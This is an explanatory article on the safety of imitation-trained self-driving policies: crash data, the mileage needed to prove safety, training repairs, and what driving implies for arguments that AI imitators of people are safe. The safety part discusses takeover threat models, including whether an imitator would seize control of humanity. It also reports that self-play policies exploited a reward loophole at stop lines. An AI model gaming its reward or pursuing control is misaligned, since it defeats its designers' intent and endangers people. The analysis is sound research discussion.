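- Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on within five seconds before impact. NHTSA's July letter uses 15 seconds and its reporting rule 30, so the three counts can differ.
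- Some crashes may be missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD in a uniform way, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

Waymo's comparison is better, because nobody sits at the wheel and the researchers matched the human crash figures to the places where the taxis drive. But Waymo is assessing its own product, and the comparison depends on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. It also doesn't show how safe imitation is by itself, since Waymo's system doesn't rely on imitation alone.

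### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but their rate is the hardest to measure because they are so rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by their death rate.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile. The probability of none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

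$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred million miles without a death shows only that the death rate is probably below 3 per 100 million miles. The US rate in 2024 was 1.19, and lowering the upper limit to that rate would take 3 / 0.0000000119, or about 252 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover.

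Even that is optimistic, because a good system may well have a death by chance. The table shows how far a system must drive, for different numbers of deaths, before the upper limit falls to 1.19. The last column gives the chance that a system truly twice as safe as people has no more than that many deaths over that distance.

| Deaths | Miles needed | Chance for a system twice as safe as people |
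|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million | 22% |
| 1 | 399 million | 31% |
| 3 | 652 million | 46% |
| 10 | 1.4 billion | 77% |

To estimate the rate itself to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

The figure of 1.19 is for deaths. The rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes is higher, about 1.7 per 100 million miles, because many of these crashes involve more than one vehicle. If a company counts the fatal crashes its cars are involved in, 1.7 is the right comparison, and about 180 million miles without such a crash are enough.

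### What today's fleets can establish

Driving these distances was not feasible in 2016. Tesla now claims, in a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, that its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That total, which includes miles driven by hand, would be about 206 million miles a day, enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in a day and a half. Calculating a rate for FSD would require the mileage in each driving mode, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to report by month.

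Tesla claims several billion miles for FSD alone. That would be enough to measure the death rate of supervised FSD fairly well, if the count of deaths were complete and recorded which system was on. Even more supervised miles wouldn't show how the policy drives without a supervisor. Miles driven with an old version of the software are also weak evidence about a new one.

Driverless mileage is much scarcer. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by early 2026. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. Evidence that Waymo's taxis cause fewer serious injuries gives good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the mileage alone doesn't prove it.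 NHTSA puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 cars. If each drove 200 miles a day without a human supervisor, the fleet would need almost three and a half years to reach 252 million miles.

Total mileage is an even weaker guide to performance in rare emergencies. In the same post, Tesla argues that because of its fleet's mileage, FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At 206 million miles a day, the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles event about 75 times a year. But the policy learns the right response only if the drivers reacted well, someone finds the recordings, and training gives them enough weight.

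Tesla could test whether FSD has learned the response, because the 3/n rule works for events as well as for miles. If FSD handled 30 emergencies of one kind without a failure, its failure rate in them would probably be below 10%. The 30 would have to be emergencies in which FSD was driving and the supervisor didn't step in first, and Tesla would also have to keep a count of those in which the supervisor did.

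## Attempts to repair the failures, and what they achieve

Most repairs start from a policy trained by imitation and add something its recordings lack. The smallest change is to choose better recordings of human drivers to copy. Larger changes add examples of bad driving, a reward, written reasoning, or a check on the policy's output.

### Better recordings

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can sensibly train on, so software has to pick out the useful scenes. In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues combine the usual criteria into one score:

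$$V(s) = w_r\,R(s) + w_u\,U(s\mid\theta) + w_d\,D(s\mid\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$$

R measures how dangerous scene s is, U measures how uncertain the policy is about it with the current weights θ, and D measures how much it differs from the existing training data. The three w coefficients set how much each term counts. A scene loses value once the policy can handle it, so engineers have to rescore the archive as training progresses.

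Selecting hard training scenes can help a lot, as it did when Lu and colleagues trained a cloned policy on only the hardest 10%. But only scenes the fleet has recorded can be selected, and the policy still copies what the driver did, even if the driver braked late.

Supervised self-driving cars provide another kind of recording. When the supervisor takes over, the recording shows how a person got out of a situation that the policy got into. This resembles DAgger, except that the person decides when to intervene. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a policy that directly copied such takeovers completed 75.3% of a set of difficult closed-loop scenarios, while a policy optimized for objectives fixed in advance, such as avoiding collisions, completed about 72%. The paper's own method did best in four of the five categories. In one scene, it braked early for a pedestrian and slowed almost to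 a stop.

Takeovers often come late, though. A supervisor who steps in at the last moment demonstrates an emergency stop, even though slowing down earlier would have made it unnecessary. The seconds before a takeover include the moment when the car should have slowed, but they record the policy's own bad driving, so training it to copy them would be a mistake. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a system that keeps these seconds and labels them with warnings such as "decelerate".

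### Generated emergencies

A simulator can produce emergencies without putting anyone at risk. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method in which a second network, the attacker, controls another vehicle and learns to cause trouble for the driving policy:

1. The attacker proposes several paths for the other vehicle in a recorded traffic scene.
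2. A program estimates how much reward the policy would collect against each path, using routes the policy recently took in that scene.
3. The program picks one of the paths at random, favoring those that would hurt the policy most. The policy drives against it and learns by reward.
4. The attacker learns to propose more harmful paths, but a penalty keeps it close to ordinary traffic.

In theory, the best attacker chooses a path Y with probability

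$$P_{\text{attack}}(Y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\; e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

P_traffic is the path's probability under a model of ordinary traffic, J is the reward the policy would receive, and a smaller τ makes the attacker more aggressive. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 99% chance of staying there and a 1% chance of cutting in, and a cut-in would reduce the policy's reward by 5τ. The attacker multiplies the odds of a cut-in by e⁵, or about 148, so it cuts in about 60% of the time.

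Further training with ADV-0 reduced the crash rates of two imitation-trained planners from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both still crashed partly because they had trouble recovering once an attack pushed them into situations outside their original training data. The planners received the positions of other vehicles directly, so these tests don't cover failures to recognize something in a camera image.

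A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will continue, can generate the images too. Xu and colleagues warn that simulated or generated traffic can drift from real behavior. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the electronics and car maker Xiaomi claims substantially fewer collisions from a policy it trained by reward inside its own world model. Xiaomi also tested the policy in simulation, so the test won't reveal any mistake that the training and test simulations share, such as one about how pedestrians move.

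Evidence from physical cars is scarce. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test-track experiment in which a pedestrian dummy emerged in front of a full-size car. The original policy got past the dummy without the safety driver having to brake in one of five runs. It succeeded in four of five runs after further training in open loop, and in two of five after further training in closed loop. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as one success versus four about one time in ten.

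The version that managed four runs slowed by 1.7 meters per second after the dummy appeared, compared with just under 1.0 for the original, but no version stopped completely. On recorded observations, the four-run version avoided collisions in the critical phase 99% of the time, up from 78%. Its score for slowing down in anticipation rose slightly, but its score for braking in response to the pedestrian didn't improve.

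### Learning from bad examples

Generated scenes have no human driver to copy, and neither do scenes the policy reaches through its own mistakes. One solution is to train the policy to avoid bad paths without specifying a single correct one.

Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, let an imitation-trained planner drive through 12-second simulated scenes and collected those in which it failed. A program then checked every path the planner could have chosen against the recorded movements of the other vehicles. It marked a path as valid if the car stayed on the road, hit nothing, obeyed the traffic rules and made reasonable progress. The new loss is

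$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}} = -\log \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{valid}} \pi(a)$$

where π(a) is the probability the planner gives to path a. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can both be valid, so the planner has no reason to average them.

Training on the planner's own failures reduced collisions from 29.1% of test scenes to 15.7%. When the team used the same loss on the demonstrator's recordings, the rate fell only to 28.1%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the change in training data. The method assumes that other vehicles don't react to the car, so the team kept the scenes short.

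DriveDPO, by Shang and colleagues, uses ordinary recordings but grades every path on its menu in two ways. One grade measures similarity to the human's path. The other is the NAVSIM safety score, which drops to zero if the car causes a crash with another road user or leaves the road. The policy first learns to match a target that combines both:

$$p(a) \;\propto\; \text{similarity}(a)^{0.1} \times \text{safety}(a)$$

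In the example of the broken-down truck, stopping two meters too late now gets a probability of zero because the car hits the truck. Similarity has little effect because its exponent is small. A path a thousand times less similar than another loses only half its weight, the same as if its safety score were halved.

A second stage trains on pairs of paths. From 1,024 paths that the policy proposes, a program selects the one with the highest combined grade as the winner, a_w. The loser, a_l, is the path closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3. The loss is

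$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

where π_ref is a frozen reference copy of the policy, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable and the loser less probable than they were in the reference copy. Training thus works directly against paths that look human but are unsafe.

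The table shows NAVSIM scores out of 100.

| Training signal | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| Safety score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Both, then pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |
| Recorded human driving | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

Training on the safety score alone kept the car on the road but led to more collisions than imitation did. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving by a policy that ignores what people would do. The best purely imitation-trained rival scored 88.1 overall, 1.9 points below DriveDPO. On Bench2Drive, where the policy drives the car itself, DriveDPO completed 30.6% of the routes without a violation, compared with 30.0% for an older imitation-trained network. Neither test measures performance in emergencies separately from other driving.

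Zhang and colleagues make similar use of the unsafe paths that they found close to the human's. Their method, NegWAM, further trains a world model that also plans the car's path. One added loss pushes the planned path away from each unsafe one:

$$\ell = \max(0.9\,a - d,\; 0)$$

Here a is the distance between the unsafe path and the human's, and d is the distance between the unsafe path and the planned one. If the human's path is 0.8 meters from the unsafe path, the loss applies whenever the planned path comes within 0.72 meters of the unsafe path. A plan identical to the human's has d = a and is not penalized. A second loss trains the network to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones for the current scene.

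On navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, NegWAM scored 40.4. The starting model scored 37.7, or 38.2 after the same amount of further training without the new losses. The gain came mainly from staying on the road. The collision part of the score didn't improve in either the original scenes (96.8 before, 96.6 after) or generated continuations of them (79.5 before, 79.2 after).

Zhang and colleagues also tested NegWAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that it hadn't trained on. They compared NegWAM with DriveWAM, whose design it follows.

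| HUGSIM difficulty | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |

The average rose from 27.2 to 30.6 entirely because of the easy scenes. The declines on the other scenes are small and could be chance, but NegWAM clearly didn't solve the hard ones, probably because its unsafe examples are all within a meter of normal driving. The policy learns from them to keep half a meter more clearance, whereas an emergency may require a completely different maneuver. Slow planning is another obstacle. NegWAM takes about 0.88 seconds to compute a plan on the hardware used, and a car traveling at 15 meters per second covers 13 meters in that time.

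### Rewards

In training by reward, the policy tries actions, and those that lead to more reward become more likely. An early application to emergencies, *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020), trained one policy to copy timid driving and another to copy aggressive driving. Only a third policy, which chose when to use each, was trained by reward.

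They chose this design because the right action in a near-accident can change abruptly. A driver waiting to turn left should go if an oncoming car is slow enough, but wait if it is slightly faster. A network that learns a smooth compromise between these actions may pull out slowly, which is worse than either. With two styles to switch between, the car can change its behavior at once, and the reward can be simple, with a small penalty for each moment that passes and a very large one for a collision.

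Cao and colleagues tested the method in five simulated scenes, such as a car that stops abruptly or one that cuts in from the opposite direction. The switching policy collided less often than a policy trained by plain imitation on both styles mixed together. It collided about as often as the timid policy but arrived sooner. But it can't perform a maneuver that neither style contains, such as a hard swerve.

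In *DeFIX*, Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a new policy at a place where an imitation-trained one had failed. In their experiment, the car had to get around a vehicle stuck in the road. A classifier then selected which policy should drive at each moment. They planned to repeat this for every new kind of failure, so each kind has to happen once before it can be fixed.

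Later methods use the reward to change the driving policy itself, as in Waymo's combination of cloning and reward. This takes a lot of computation for a policy that drives from camera images, because the simulator has to produce new images after every action. *OPTED* (2026) avoids much of this computation by first training a teacher by reward on a simple map that shows other road users as boxes. The teacher then corrects the camera policy while that policy drives, much as a demonstrator does in DAgger. This multiplied the driving scores of two camera policies by 1.6 and 9.5, with about a thousandth of the simulator practice that direct training by reward needed. But the teacher may react to things that the cameras miss, such as a child behind a bus.

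Closed-loop practice can leave the most serious errors in place. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by letting it practice in 3D reconstructions of real drives. Over three training runs, the final policy had 44 at-fault frontal collisions, about 15 per run. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human driver's timing is known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. It tended to hit oncoming traffic in left turns, cross traffic at stop lines and standing vehicles in right turns. These collisions happened at ordinary junctions, and waiting would often have prevented them.

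### Self-play

In self-play, the same policy controls many cars in a simulator and learns through rewards from their interactions. Early in training these cars drive badly, so the policy practices many situations that careful drivers avoid. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts close to the edge of the road. The self-play policy slows down and steers back into the lane, while a cloned policy with the same network design drifts off the road.

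In *DriveZero* (2026), policies trained among up to ten copies of themselves did about as well as one trained only among recorded and rule-controlled traffic. The benefit may therefore come mostly from practicing with a reward rather than from the copies.

Cars that learn only from each other can also develop habits that don't work with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to use them on real roads. The policies drove through the test intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. This reliance is particularly dangerous in emergencies because they often begin when someone else does not cooperate.

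A small amount of human driving data may be enough to prevent such habits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds an imitation term based on 30 minutes of recorded driving to a simple reward for reaching the destination safely. Comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours, 2,500 times as much. The resulting policies coordinated well with recorded human drivers they hadn't trained on. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for behavior that is likely under a large model of human traffic. Neither method depends on recordings of emergencies, but both favor behavior that resembles normal driving, and the right response to an emergency may be unusual.

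### Reasoning in words

People can handle a fallen scooter because they know things about scooters, riders and roads that they didn't learn while driving. Language models have learned some of this from text, and several companies and research groups now build driving policies around them.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* is trained to produce a written explanation along with a path. People and an automatic labeling system first wrote explanations for recorded drives, linking the driver's actions to their causes in the scene. The network learned from these examples and was then trained by reward. NVIDIA also built an evaluator, based on a language model, to grade the explanations. If a scooter falls over ahead, the network might write that a rider is down in the lane and the car must stop, then plan a path that brings the car to a stop.

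An ordinary recording shows that the driver braked, and the explanation adds that it was for the pedestrian. This could make it harder for a policy to learn from a brake light or from the car's own motion. But the labeler has to guess the driver's reason, and may describe a distracted driver's late reaction as a sensible decision. The network also still learns to copy, and its planned path may not match its explanation, even when the explanation is correct. It could describe the fallen rider accurately and still plan to continue, because the car continues in most of its training data.

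The evidence on whether written reasoning helps in emergencies is indirect. The newer Alpamayo 1.5 did slightly better than other leading systems on Waymo's unusual scenes, while SimLingo, which contains a small language model, often collided in the Safe2Drive tests. Neither result isolates the effect of the reasoning from the rest of the network. A fair test would run the same network through emergencies with and without its written reasoning, and count the time spent writing.

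### Checks while driving

The methods so far change the policy before it drives. A check can also reject a bad path on the road. DriveSafer, by Sural and Rajkumar, adds penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly during training, and then checks each plan as follows:

1. The policy proposes its best path and two alternatives.
2. A program makes variations of the best path by changing its speed or direction by 5% or shifting it sideways by less than a meter.
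3. The program scores all of these against the map and the predicted positions of other road users.
4. The car follows the safest one.

In 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the number of plans with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340, and the number that left the road fell from 448 to 154. Other failures fell by only 9%, from 205 to 186. The collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

This is partly because the small variations stay close to the original plan. If the car plans to continue at 15 meters per second for four seconds, it will cover 60 meters, and a variation that is 5% slower will cover 57. Neither would avoid a child standing 40 meters ahead, so the car can stop in time only if one of the policy's two alternatives involves stopping. The check also rejects paths based on the system's own predictions of where others will be, so it can't account for a child that the system hasn't detected.

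A check with a wider choice of paths might achieve more. In the navhard results that Zhang and colleagues list, a planner called DriveFuture scores 34.6 by itself and 55.5 with a separate network that rates candidate paths. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scores 56.6, well above NegWAM's 40.4. PDM-Closed has an unfair advantage because it gets the exact positions of everything around it, but its result suggests that a rule-based fallback could be valuable in hard scenes if perception is good enough.

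Waymo already checks every proposed path with a second system. It is harder to decide what such a system should do after rejecting a path. Braking is usually the safest default, but stopping in a live lane can be dangerous, whatever the reason for the stop, as the deaths of drivers in stationary Teslas on freeways show.

A detector of unfamiliar scenes could slow the car before the policy makes a mistake. It could use the same measures of uncertainty and novelty that engineers use to search recordings, but false alarms matter much more on the road. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

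Unfamiliar scenes also aren't the same as dangerous ones. A truck painted with a forest may be new to the policy but harmless, while a bus at the curb looks ordinary even when a child is behind it. Dagdanov and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem by learning from actual failures, but it recognizes only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

### What generated scenes and rewards leave out

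Critics can object that generated emergencies contain only what their makers imagined or their models learned. Cao and colleagues designed all five of their scenes by hand. In the simulator behind *TerraTransfer* (2026), cars learn through self-play, but a program places the pedestrians and obstacles. ADV-0 searches for harmful movements automatically, but its formula multiplies harm by probability under the traffic model, so the attacker never makes a movement to which the traffic model assigns zero probability, however harmful it would be. ADV-0 also varies only the paths of other vehicles, so it can't generate a mattress falling off a truck.

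ADV-0 comes with a mathematical guarantee for real traffic, but it is too weak to answer the objection:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\geq\; J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D}$$

J is the policy's expected reward in real or attacked traffic, V_max is the highest possible expected reward, γ discounts later rewards, and D measures how far the attacker departs from the traffic model. With a typical γ of 0.99, the fraction is 140 times V_max. Even for a policy that performs perfectly under attack, the guarantee is above zero only if D is below about 0.00005. An attacker that close to ordinary traffic would hardly attack at all. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which the objection disputes.

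The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. ADV-0 tested policies on rare and dangerous scenes selected from real recordings, including some where vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. Policies trained by reward against the attacker had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained on unaltered recorded traffic. So generated scenes don't have to match a real emergency exactly to be useful. The objection is strongest for new kinds of events, because a policy trained on many cut-ins may still fail to handle the mattress.

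Someone also has to specify the reward, and may get it wrong. Dagdanov and colleagues' reward usually gives 50 points for each step in which the car brakes for a red light, a vehicle or a pedestrian, and subtracts 1,500 for a collision. Thirty such steps therefore cancel out the penalty for a collision. A crash also ends the practice run, which gives the policy another reason to avoid one, but the numbers still don't reflect how bad a crash is. The test-track team suspects that closed-loop training did worse in its experiment because it put too much emphasis on the first point of the planned path. The early arrivals in *Lao Siji* may come partly from a rule about pace in the teacher's driving, though no experiment tested that rule alone.

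Imitation only partly avoids the problem of a badly specified objective, because it trains the policy to minimize distance from the human's path, which is a poor measure of danger. A policy trained this way still stays close to human driving in familiar scenes, whereas training by reward steers the policy toward any loophole that raises the reward. Shang and colleagues' table supports using both, since training on the safety score alone led to more collisions than imitation, and combining the two led to fewer.

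### How much of the imitator is left

A policy trained on better recordings still copies a person in every situation. Cao and colleagues' system also copies every steering and braking command, but it uses the reward to choose which driving style to copy at the moment of danger. DriveSafer also leaves most of the driving to the policy, and its check can replace a path with only a few alternatives.

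DriveDPO goes further: its candidate paths come from human driving, but a safety score mostly determines which ones the policy learns to choose. Alpamayo-R1 first learns to copy both the driver's path and someone's explanation of it. It is then trained by reward, and outsiders can't easily measure how much this changes the result.

Cornelisse and colleagues use 30 minutes of recordings only to keep the policy's driving similar to people's, and the policy learns to avoid collisions from reward. The self-play teacher in *TerraTransfer* uses no recorded human driving. *OPTED* trains a camera policy to copy human demonstrations first, and then to copy a program whose own training included crashes.

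## What driving implies for imitators in rare high-stakes situations

A system trained to copy people should be about as safe as the people it copies. This simple safety argument applies to any imitator, including one that moves a robot arm or answers email, but it offers less support for a driving policy the more that policy relies on rewards and checks. Driving is a good place to test the argument because researchers know fairly well how safe the drivers being copied are.

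### Who makes the argument

*Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post, contains an early, informal version of the idea. It proposes recording what a group of well-meaning people type in response to whatever a computer shows them, training a policy to respond as they do, and running many fast copies of it. The author expects this to be safe if there are enough recordings.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should copy people well.

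This claim is narrower than saying that an imitator is about as safe as people in general. Most of the paper answers six objections, many of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. Crashes of driving policies provide no evidence about such subroutines, but they are relevant to an objection in Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). An imitator of human decisions would have to learn something like human planning, and Krueger doubts that it would learn exactly the right process. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit and becomes dangerous.

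Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to explain all of its training data, and nobody in the data pursues a goal by first taking over the world. They expect an advanced algorithm to find a slightly different explanation if it fits the data better.

Driving supports part of Krueger's objection. Policies that respond to the brake light or repeat their last action have learned a different process from the driver's, and the recordings may contain nothing that would correct them during training. But the process they learned is cruder than human driving, while Krueger's scenario requires a more powerful planner than the demonstrator.

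### Three separate claims

It is tempting to conclude from driving that imitators fail just when failure is most costly. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Imitators make larger errors on rare inputs.
- Rare inputs are often the high-stakes ones, because competent demonstrators avoid danger.
- Errors on those inputs turn into catastrophic actions.

Driving moderately supports the claim that imitators make larger errors in rare high-stakes situations. In Waymo's simulated tests, failures rose more steeply as scenes got harder for cloned policies than for a policy trained by reward, but the tests ranked scenes by difficulty rather than rarity. Rarity alone doesn't make a policy fail, since one that has learned to brake for anything solid in its path can handle an object it has never encountered. Some networks also run red lights, even though red lights are common in driving recordings.

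The evidence is strongest for the claim that competent people's demonstrations contain few dangerous situations. Near-crashes are rare in ordinary driving and rarer still among careful drivers. In other activities too, people who are good at avoiding danger leave few recordings of how to recover from it. But this depends on who is recorded. Recordings of firefighters and trauma surgeons would contain many emergencies, because handling emergencies is their job.

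Whether an error becomes a catastrophe depends mostly on the activity. A car that brakes half a second late can kill someone, but in many other activities people can notice a mistake and correct it. One participant in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* argues that small or moderate errors in an imitator's model of human values wouldn't be world-ending.

One wrong action can cause a fatal crash, but taking control of humanity would presumably require a long series of successful actions that no demonstrator has ever performed. Copying errors are more likely to interrupt such a series than complete it. The failures of driving imitators are therefore weak evidence against Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction, but much better evidence against trusting an imitator with decisions where a single mistake can kill.

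But their argument has a gap that driving helps to explain. Nobody has ever had a realistic chance to take total control of humanity, so we can't infer from history that people would turn one down. An imitator that got the chance would be in a situation missing from its training data, like a driving policy that encounters a falling scooter for the first time.

Even a modest weakness in emergencies can outweigh good routine driving. Suppose near-crashes occur at the lower rate, 55 per million miles, and a policy fails in 10% of those that people escape. If one failure in 200 is fatal, about the share among vehicles in police-reported crashes, the policy adds 2.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The human rate is about 1.7, so the policy would have more than twice as many fatal crashes as people do. The fatal share is a guess, since many failed escapes would end in minor contact.

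### How close a copy has to be

A guarantee of safety through imitation would need a limit on how much the imitator can differ from the demonstrator over whole episodes. An episode includes everything that follows from the imitator's own actions, so the limit has to cover drift as well. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event:

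$$\delta = \max_{A}\,\big|P_I(A) - P_D(A)\big|$$

P_I(A) is the probability of event A when the imitator acts, and P_D(A) is its probability when the demonstrator acts. A catastrophe C is one such event, so it follows directly that

$$P_I(C) \leq P_D(C) + \delta$$

Suppose an episode is one mile of driving and the demonstrator's risk of a death is one in a hundred million, which is close to the US rate. An imitator with δ = 0.001 would be a very faithful copy, but the formula only limits its risk to 0.00100001, about 100,000 times the demonstrator's. This limit can't be improved without further information, because a policy that drives exactly like the demonstrator, except that it kills someone on one additional mile in a thousand, has a δ of 0.001.

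Guaranteeing at most twice the demonstrator's risk requires δ to be no larger than one in a hundred million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300 million one-mile drives with no departure from what the demonstrator might have done. Someone would also have to recognize every departure, which is hard because human drivers don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

Being hard to tell apart from a person is a far weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose δ is one in a million, which allows about 100 times the demonstrator's risk. A judge gets recordings of 10,000 separate one-mile drives, all by the imitator or all by the demonstrator, and must decide who drove. The total variation between the two sets of recordings is at most 10,000 times δ, or 0.01. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, even a perfect judge is right at most 50.5% of the time. Cohen and Hutter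 are right that a system that took over the world would be easy to distinguish from a person, but the takeover would have to happen before it became easy.

Total variation is also too strict, because it counts a policy as different even if it steers only a millimeter differently from the demonstrator. δ can therefore be close to 1 for a safe policy. Comparing only whether someone died would ignore such harmless differences, but δ would then be the difference between the policy's death rate and the demonstrator's, and measuring it would require counting deaths.

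The difference can also be bounded theoretically, by assuming that the demonstrator is consistent and that one of the candidate policies matches it exactly. The bound by Foster and colleagues is then inversely proportional to the number of recorded drives. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, limiting the additional risk per drive to one in a hundred million would take about 14 billion recorded drives, whereas the SHRP 2 study recorded 5.5 million trips. Real policies may need fewer drives, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they will.

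### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid the need for a near-perfect copy by letting the imitator hand over decisions it is unsure about. It works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. Models that predict the demonstrator's choices well gain weight.
2. At each decision, the imitator considers only the models with the most weight. A setting called α determines how many it keeps, and a smaller α keeps more.
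3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives to that action, and acts with that probability.
4. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose one model gives braking a probability of 0.9 and continuing 0.1, while another gives braking 0.2 and continuing 0.8. The imitator brakes with probability 0.2, continues with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. If both models had given braking 0.9, it would hardly ever have asked.

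Cohen and colleagues prove that their imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. Their proof covers a world that never restarts. They point out that earlier theory applies to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not to one with only a single car.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. One of the models on the list has to be exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues consider infeasible in many contexts. α has to be well below that model's initial weight, which the engineers don't know. The world also has to respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

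The guarantee is also weak in numbers. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe when the demonstrator makes all t decisions. For very small p, two of the theorems together give roughly

$$P_I(C) \;\lesssim\; \frac{t^2 s}{(\ln 1/p)^3} + \frac{\alpha}{w}, \qquad s = \frac{k}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where w is the initial weight of the correct model and k is the number of possible actions. The logarithm makes the limit fall very slowly. If the demonstrator's risk drops from one in 10,000 to one in a hundred million, the logarithm doubles and the first term shrinks only by a factor of eight.

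A one-minute drive might involve 600 decisions and two possible actions, and we can generously assume that the correct model starts with half the total weight. With α = 0.05, the first term then falls below 1 only when the demonstrator's risk is less than about one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The second term is 0.1 whatever the demonstrator's risk. A smaller α reduces the second term but makes the first much larger. The theorem shows that asking can work in principle, but it gives no useful bound for a driver whose risk is one in a hundred million.

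The method may work far better than it is guaranteed to. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client quit. The theoretical limit on requests exceeds 10⁴², so it is useless here. But the imitator's list of about half a million models included the correct one, and the travel agent could always answer before a client noticed anything.

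Researchers disagree about how often an imitator would have to ask for help in a realistic setting. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the method, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a case with N possible models and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model predicts something other than the correct action. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask every time, and N could be astronomically large. Cohen accepts the example but considers it unrealistic, because most wrong models would make a mistake early and lose their weight.

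### Why a car can't wait for an answer

The theory assumes that the situation doesn't change while the demonstrator decides. But a car traveling at 15 meters per second covers 30 meters, about its whole stopping distance, if a person takes two seconds to understand the scene and respond. In the stormy night scene from Safe2Drive, SimLingo had less than a second to respond.

The imitator could request help earlier, as soon as the scene becomes unfamiliar. This might work when cones and flares close a freeway, because they are visible from far away. It wouldn't work for a child behind a bus, because the bus looks like thousands of others. All the models may output the same action, driving past, in which case the imitator wouldn't request help.

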